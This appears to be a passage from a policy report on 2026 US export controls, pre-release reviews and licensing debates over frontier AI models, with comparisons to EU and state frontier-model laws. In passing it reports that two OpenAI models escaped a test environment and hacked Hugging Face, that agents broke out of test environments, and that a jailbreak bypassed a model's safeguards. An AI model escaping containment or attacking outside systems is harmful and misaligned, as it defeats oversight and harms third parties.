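| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license before foreigners may use either model, and Anthropic shuts both down |
| June 26 | The department lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| June 30 | The department withdraws its June 12 letter, and Anthropic restores public access the next day |
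| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| August 4 | Officials brief selected companies on a voluntary framework that they will not publish |
| Early November | The White House cyber office refuses to release key documents about the framework |

The government's concern began in April, when Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the White House asked the company not to offer it to more customers. Officials feared that the model would reach the wrong people. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government, a concern that had more to do with the government's own needs than with safety.

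### The June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies but may not be able to study the test beforehand, whereas China publishes its content standard.

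Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Press reports usually describe this as a review before public release, but a lab that followed the whole procedure would make a limited release to those partners between the government review and the public release. The order sets no time limit on the limited release.

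The order's statement that it authorizes no mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. It does not prevent an agency from requiring a license under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### How an export rule took two models offline

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Export law could remove a product from the American market because of how several rules combined:

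1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology.
2. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for particular transactions. The letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation.
3. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
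4. The June letter required a license before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.
5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

This was an origin-based rule, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by serving customers from another country.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner worldwide.

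It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's computers. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

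The government could argue that access to a model is an export because a foreign rival can copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument, since the deemed-export rule exempts finished software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's case more plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions a model gives for a cyberattack might qualify. Even then, this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers.

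Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The department withdrew the letter a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. Until they do, the government can threaten to send another letter, and no developer can be sure of winning in court.

### Did the shutdown make anyone safer?

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws.

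Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's own tests of the claim. Fable had produced one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. If the tests are right, the government removed a product whose rivals had the same dangerous ability.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. More than two weeks offline therefore seems to have directly improved safety only a little.

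Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. DW reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them. These promises could improve safety more than the filter did, but they resemble the conditions of a license.

The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the department acted three days after the release. A review before launch gives a developer little certainty if officials can reverse the result at any time. Biogen objected to yearly permits in Cambridge for the same reason.

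### Holding back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, but the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to start with a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

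OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the first group included around 20 organizations. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

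The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, which a small lab might not be able to afford. The public release came 13 days after the preview.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which they presented to companies at the White House on August 4. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models. During a review of up to 30 days, a developer would have to keep the model in a highly secure environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

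The limits on employees address a gap in China's filing system, which does not cover a lab's internal use of its models. But officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a lab could still use a model internally for months before the review.

In July two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face found that they carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). At least one of the models was unreleased, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the attack.

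The administration said it kept the framework secret for national security reasons and because the framework was still changing. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the White House cyber office still declined to produce the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers or who may read it. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether a lab in the program may still share its models with foreign governments.

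### Whether this is licensing

The administration denies that it approves releases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing is voluntary.

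The reply is correct about the order and, formally, about GPT-5.6, since no law prevented OpenAI from releasing it. But it does not apply to Anthropic's position between June 12 and June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that a license was "no longer required" for Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so the department had evidently required one until then (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

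Whether OpenAI agreed voluntarily depends on what would have happened if it had refused. The Center for American Progress, a center-left think tank, sees the letter to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer. OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the letter, so fear may not be the only reason it agreed. Still, a company that has just seen a rival lose two products has good reason to treat a request as an order. This makes the arrangement a de facto license for the few labs whose models worry the government, even though most developers need no permission.

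Critics on the right and left call the framework a licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. In a September letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework, though they accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret.

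### The charge of arbitrary approval

Critics fear that officials could approve one company's model and block another's for political reasons. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a model, or who delays a lab's release because the president's family has invested in a competitor.

Anthropic's history with the administration makes the fear credible. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company sought to keep the military from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". When the June letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the letter confirmed the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking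 abilities.

Some evidence points the other way. The administration restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although its maker was not in the same dispute, and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Anthropic had described its own models' hacking abilities as dangerous, so officials could reasonably have taken the warning seriously. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that the company had supplied the legal argument itself and "called it a brand". The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos too.

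Anthropic received a binding order, while OpenAI received only a request. The difference could reflect favoritism, or the fact that Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Published criteria would let outsiders compare the two decisions. Without them, a company that officials dislike has to accept the government's explanation or sue, and a lawsuit may outlast the model's commercial life.

### Who bears the burden

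On paper, the framework mainly burdens the leading labs. The United States exempts open-weight models, and many companies with less advanced systems would also not be subject to review. A challenger could therefore sell a weaker model immediately while the leaders waited. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie.

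That advantage ends when a challenger with a closed model catches up. In the earlier invented example, a month's delay costs 5 percent of expected earnings. The entrant would lose $15 million, or 30 percent of its $50 million expected gain, while the incumbent would lose $150 million, or about 5 percent of its $2.75 billion. Anthropic also kept selling its older models during the shutdown, which a newcomer with one model could not do.

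Government contacts probably matter more than the length of the review. Fortune (2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" took part in the August briefing, but Semafor reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. Another Semafor report described industry concern that companies without a briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew too little about.

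Published requirements can speed up approval, as they did for heart devices. A lab invited to see the framework can prepare the right tests and security measures in advance, while a rival that was not invited must guess what is required. Even if officials treat both applications fairly, the uninvited lab would probably take longer to win approval.

A review could also become a selling point. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some open-weight developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Open-weight developers might not be able to apply for the same approval. Evidence from home services suggests that official badges do little to attract customers, but a bank choosing an AI supplier may care more about them than a family hiring a painter.

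Officials told companies in August that they might add open-weight models later. A review would be hard to reconcile with this kind of release, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules against open weights would favor closed systems and let other countries lead in open ones. Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that open weights increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells cloud computing on which customers can run open models.

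### Effects on customers and investors

Reports that customers are moving to foreign models are plausible but include little data. Before the August meeting, Senate Democrats claimed that the administration's unclear policy had led more American companies to use cheaper Chinese AI (Fortune, 2026). Lower prices would attract those companies under any policy, so an increase in use would not by itself show that the June restrictions caused it.

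In early July, Fortune (2026) reported that more American businesses were discussing open models after the Anthropic shutdown. The most capable open models were Chinese. A business can run such a model on its own computers, which prevents data from reaching China, but it still faces a risk to its reputation and a possible American ban. These reports cover what companies considered and do not include purchases.

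The shutdown is also a poor test of how customers respond to losing a model. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers would have had time to build their business around it, and they could fall back on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The best period for a comparison would be June 12 to June 26, before the restriction on OpenAI's new model began. Figures on how much work Anthropic's customers moved to competitors in those two weeks would be more useful than general trends in Chinese models' popularity.

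Investors continued to back Anthropic. Kahn reported that a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion and warned that the directive might make a public share sale less attractive. Anthropic went public in November, and the first day's closing price valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Either investors did not expect more long shutdowns, or they thought the company's growth mattered more. The controls may still have cost Anthropic money, and investors might treat a start-up with one model differently.

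### Proposals to replace the system

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, including an open-weight one, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote by Congress to overturn the decision. Such a system would cost most small developers nothing because it would require no routine application. A small company whose model was restricted would need quick access to a court, since it could run out of money during even a temporary ban.

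By August, lawmakers had introduced two bills that address parts of this problem, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would put federal oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, argues that the public can see and question the work of a civilian agency. If the agency published its requirements, small developers could prepare for them without an invitation to the White House.

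Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program before release or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. Because the threshold is based on the model's training compute rather than the company's size, the requirement would reach smaller developers as computing gets cheaper, unless Congress or the department raised the threshold.

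Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it much harder for the government to stop a model release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), officials would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a license. The draft would override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

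The draft seems a poor way to keep new competitors out. Developers could release models without waiting for approval, and the government would have to prove its case. A single national rule would also spare small companies the fixed cost of meeting several state rules. An incumbent seeking protection would more likely ask for a demanding license with expensive tests. The draft does serve Anthropic's interests in another way, since the June letter would probably have failed the draft's legal test.

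In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported giving the government power to block models that outside assessors found to present "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favoritism. The draft's standard of imminent catastrophe is higher, so a dangerous model could meet Amodei's standard for a ban but not the draft's, particularly if the danger would take months to develop.

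Dean Ball's 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an alternative in which the government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

A small lab could sell its models without joining Ball's system, unlike a company that fails to get a license under a licensing regime. But it would face lawsuits that its certified competitors were protected from, and large customers might insist on a certificate. Competition between certifiers could produce a cheaper service for small labs. It could also favor the certifier with the easiest tests, so the government would have to withdraw authorization from lax certifiers.

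The large labs have also begun to write common standards themselves. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The draft scale scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily people can find it.

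The first question could help smaller developers. A jailbreak of a model well behind the frontier would add little to what attackers could already do, so its developer would have fewer urgent fixes to make. The Amazon finding would also score low on that question if Anthropic's tests are right, so the scale would have favored the company that proposed it. Anthropic has invited other developers to join the work, but those that join later may have less influence over the rules.

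The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the nearest thing to an industry regulator. It develops and shares safety practices but has no legal power over nonmembers. Congress could give such a body more authority, as it did in finance, where most American brokers must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority and obey its rules. A new lab would then need to satisfy an organization founded by its largest competitors, and Leland's work suggests it would set its standard too high. Seats for small developers and outside experts, along with a right of appeal to a public agency, would reduce that danger.

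## European and state rules for frontier models

The European Union and three American states regulate frontier models without requiring a license. A developer can release a model whenever it likes, but it has to assess the risks, publish or file documents and report serious accidents. The EU can also take a model off the market after release. Developers warned that such rules would make them leave, and several years later their warnings can be compared with what they did.

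### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It is a market-access rule because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

The Act sorts models by the computation used to train them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Developers of models above 10^23 operations must write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

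A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, once it knows that it is developing a model in the higher tier. The Commission can also add a smaller model to that tier. Under *Article 52*, the developer can ask for a reassessment six months later, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier.

The Act describes these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework for identifying and controlling risks. It tests each new model against the framework and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office at about the time of release. It does not have to wait for the office to reply before releasing the model. It must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified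 experts.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show compliance in some other way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require safety measures, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

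The €15 million figure matters mostly to small companies, because 3 percent of turnover reaches that amount only at €500 million. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could be fined three-quarters of it, although the European Commission may set a lower fine. The Commission says it prefers technical discussions with developers and will use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received them, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. In September, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern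 mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each developer that received a request. By October the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Under a licensing system, every release would have to wait for review by those 36 people. Under the present rules, a staff shortage weakens supervision but does not delay releases, which is better for entrants and worse for safety.

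The Act may also fail to cover unreleased models, including at least one that attacked Hugging Face in July. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The duty to notify the Commission starts during development, but it is uncertain whether a developer must also test and secure a model it never intends to sell.

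### How many models the thresholds cover

Few developers now publish how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. It includes Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at about 1.1 × 10^25. Neither is near the frontier in 2026, so the threshold already covers models that the usual case for licensing would leave out.

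Using Epoch's data, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It concluded that the state laws, which use the higher figure, would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few companies. In December 2025, Anthropic published a plan for complying with California's law, so it evidently thinks the law covers its models.

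The number of models above the compute thresholds will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. It projects the total computing power available for AI, then divides the training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. These ranges are probably too low, because the underlying database includes only notable models.

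A regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The same paper forecasts that such a rule would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. It would also be harder for a developer to plan around. A rival's much larger training run could raise the threshold and exempt the developer's model, and nobody else would know the exact threshold if the rival kept the size of its run secret.

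Falling costs will also make the EU's fixed threshold outdated. California's failed bill of 2024 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, which implies about $10 million for the EU's 10^25. At the rate that *Certified Safe* reports, a run at the EU threshold will cost about $2.5 million by 2028. That figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, but many ordinary companies could afford it.

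More efficient training would also let a developer in 2028 use about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of the EU threshold, to match a 2024 model that needed 10^26. The Commission could apply the rules to such models individually if its staff noticed them in time.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and apply their strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

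| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
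| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois figures come from Carahsoft, a technology vendor, and the dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS gives the Illinois reporting deadline as 15 days. Only California's law was in force in December 2026, so there is less than a year of experience with any of these laws.

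The revenue test protects entrants better than a compute threshold can, because a new lab could spend $250 million on a model and still avoid the strictest duties until its sales reached $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab that gives its models away might never reach $500 million, however capable they were. An early draft of SB 53 would have had the state's attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers, so that the legislature could decide whether to cover them, but lawmakers dropped that provision.

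Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard because developers sell both in those states and elsewhere. About a fifth of Americans live in those states. KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy might override some of the state laws.

None of the laws lets a state block a release. Developers largely write their own safety frameworks, but a company that publishes a promise can then break the law by ignoring it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this in California by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The episode also shows a drawback of this approach, since a lab is harder to catch breaking a vague promise than a precise one.

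*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, defends this approach. Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS finds that the modest bills, which mirror what the industry already does, became law while the most demanding ones failed. Compliance therefore costs the leading labs little, but the laws mainly stop those labs from abandoning precautions they already take. The laws could have more effect on less careful labs. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities that could help with biological attacks or cyberterrorism.

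Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit. An auditor with no financial interest in the company checks whether it follows its own framework. California and New York lawmakers also considered mandatory outside reviews but removed them after industry opposition. An audit gives outsiders some of the safety work, although the developer still writes the standard the auditor applies.

California may soon go beyond transparency. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory outside oversight, baseline safety standards, a cap on AI self-improvement, and emergency power for the state to shut AI down, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Developers would still not need permission before each release, but the power to shut a model down would give the state considerable control over it, as *Certified Safe* argued about recalls.

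### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost come from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models. A study for the Commission estimated that a company selling a high-risk AI product, such as software that screens job applicants, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality control system. It put the extra cost of compliance at up to 17 percent of AI investment.

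*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Benjamin Mueller, 2021), written for a think tank that often criticizes EU technology rules, used the same study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk products at companies that did not already have such controls.

Neither figure applies directly to a frontier lab. Seventeen percent of a $250 million training run would be $42.5 million, but much of the cost of compliance is fixed and would not rise in proportion to the cost of training. The €330,000 figure is less than 0.2 percent of the same run, which is too low because testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes far more work than setting up quality controls for hiring software.

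In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations report regularly to the government. It estimated that the rule would take about 5,000 hours of work a year in total and cover no more than 15 companies. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. The estimate covers only the time spent on reports, not the tests or security measures behind them, and the department never put the rule into effect.

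Staff costs are a better guide to the full cost. Suppose a lab needs 20 people for testing, security records and dealings with regulators, at $500,000 each per year including overheads. The total would be $10 million a year, the same as the compliance cost in the earlier hypothetical example. That is 4 percent of the cost of a $250 million training run and 2 percent of the revenue at which the strict state duties begin, but four times the projected 2028 cost of a run at the EU threshold. If these assumptions are roughly right, the rules are a small burden at the frontier but could be a heavy one just above 10^25 operations.

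The leading labs would do much of this work without a law, so the law costs them less than the full price of compliance. A newcomer with no safety team has to pay for all of it.

### Threats to leave

The clearest test of a threat to leave the EU came in May 2023, when Sam Altman warned that OpenAI might withdraw, then wrote two days later that the company had no plans to leave. The Act then became stricter for general-purpose models, and OpenAI still signed the code of practice.

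California's Senate Bill 1047, contested in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. CSIS reports that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

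In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which had asked for amendments to the bill, described the talk of relocation as theater and a negotiating tactic.

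Wiener was right about the models a company sold, but the bill would also have exposed people and computing clusters in California to closer supervision. Engineers might have moved because they expected the state to pass worse laws later. The threat to leave was as much about the state's attitude toward regulation as about this bill, so it is easy to exaggerate and hard to disprove.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody learned whether companies would have left. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing clusters. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI still have their headquarters in San Francisco. That is good evidence that a transparency law does not drive labs away,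 but weak evidence about the effect of a law as strict as SB 1047.

### Late products in Europe

Companies have delayed products in Europe far more often than they have left.

| Product | American launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | Unclear |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
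| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear |

Delays in releasing AI products in the EU have ranged from about two months to eighteen. The AI Act's rules on models cannot have caused any of these delays directly, because the rules did not apply until August 2025. Ireland's privacy regulator questioned Google about Bard and asked Meta to stop training on Europeans' posts. Apple attributed its delay to the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Claude was available in Britain from its first launch but reached the EU ten months later. British privacy law was nearly identical to the EU's, so the wording of that law does not explain the wait.

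Meta went further with its open-weight models. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next models that could interpret images from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The license it published that September barred companies based in the EU from using them, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. European developers lost access because Meta did not want to deal with European rules on personal data, not because of where it had developed or trained the models.

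OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, August 7, 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties for model developers began. This is weak evidence that the duties do not delay releases, because it is one case and the Commission could not yet issue fines. Still, the timing fits the rules, which require developers to submit documents but do not make them wait for a response. A pre-release license would add that wait to the delays that privacy and competition disputes already cause.

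### What the EU privacy law did to apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law behind several of those delays, is also a market-access rule whose effects have been measured. It took effect in May 2018 and covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*.

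In their model, the law raises the cost of an app and reduces its revenue, partly because developers need consent to use personal data for advertising. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and removes it if it earns less than compliance costs. The developer of a new app has to guess its earnings and launches it only if the guess covers the cost of development and compliance.

About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps entered then fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, which suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed and that the law stopped many apps people would have wanted. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run benefit to users fell by 32 percent, not counting the value of better privacy.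 Apps became less intrusive, partly because of a trend that had started before the law.

The size of these effects is doubtful. Google was removing low-quality apps from its store during the same period, and critics argue that those removals cannot be separated from the law's effects in the data. There was also no good comparison group, since the law covered apps from every country. The direction of the effects is easier to believe, because developers described the same response. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

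Small companies that adapt someone else's model are closer than frontier labs to the makers of small apps, many of whom earned too little to pay for a lawyer. The EU has so far spared most of these companies a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on those duties for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that is more than 3 × 10^24 operations, far beyond what a tutoring company would use to retrain a chatbot on its own lessons.

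## Where AI labs have set up and why

An AI lab can be registered in one country and have its headquarters, researchers, computing centers and customers in others. Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that hopes to build superintelligence from systems that learn by trial and error, is a British company headquartered in London. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026), two American venture capital firms led its first funding round, and it gets computing power through a partnership with Google Cloud.

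Each of these locations can bring a lab under different rules. A place-based training license would apply where the computers are, and a market-access rule applies where the customers are. A lab can also be subject to rules where it is registered. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco but is a Delaware company, so its 2025 reorganization had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. xAI built its main computing center in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, while many of its researchers worked in the San Francisco Bay Area. News that a lab has moved usually refers to its headquarters, and the other locations may not have changed.

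### Founders mostly stayed where they were

Most of the leading labs opened in a city where their founders already worked.

| Lab | Headquarters | Where the founders had been working | Main early backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | London | London | Several countries, including the American investor Peter Thiel |
| OpenAI, 2015 | San Francisco | Mostly the San Francisco Bay Area | American donors |
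| Anthropic, 2021 | San Francisco | San Francisco | Led by the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn |
| Mistral AI, 2023 | Paris | Paris | Led by an American firm |
| AMI Labs, 2026 | Paris | New York and Paris | European and American |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | London | London | Led by American firms |

Demis Hassabis has said in interviews that Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, doubted a great technology company could grow outside Silicon Valley. Hassabis defended the choice of London, arguing that it had graduates from some of the world's best universities and few companies offering them ambitious research jobs. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab stayed in London.

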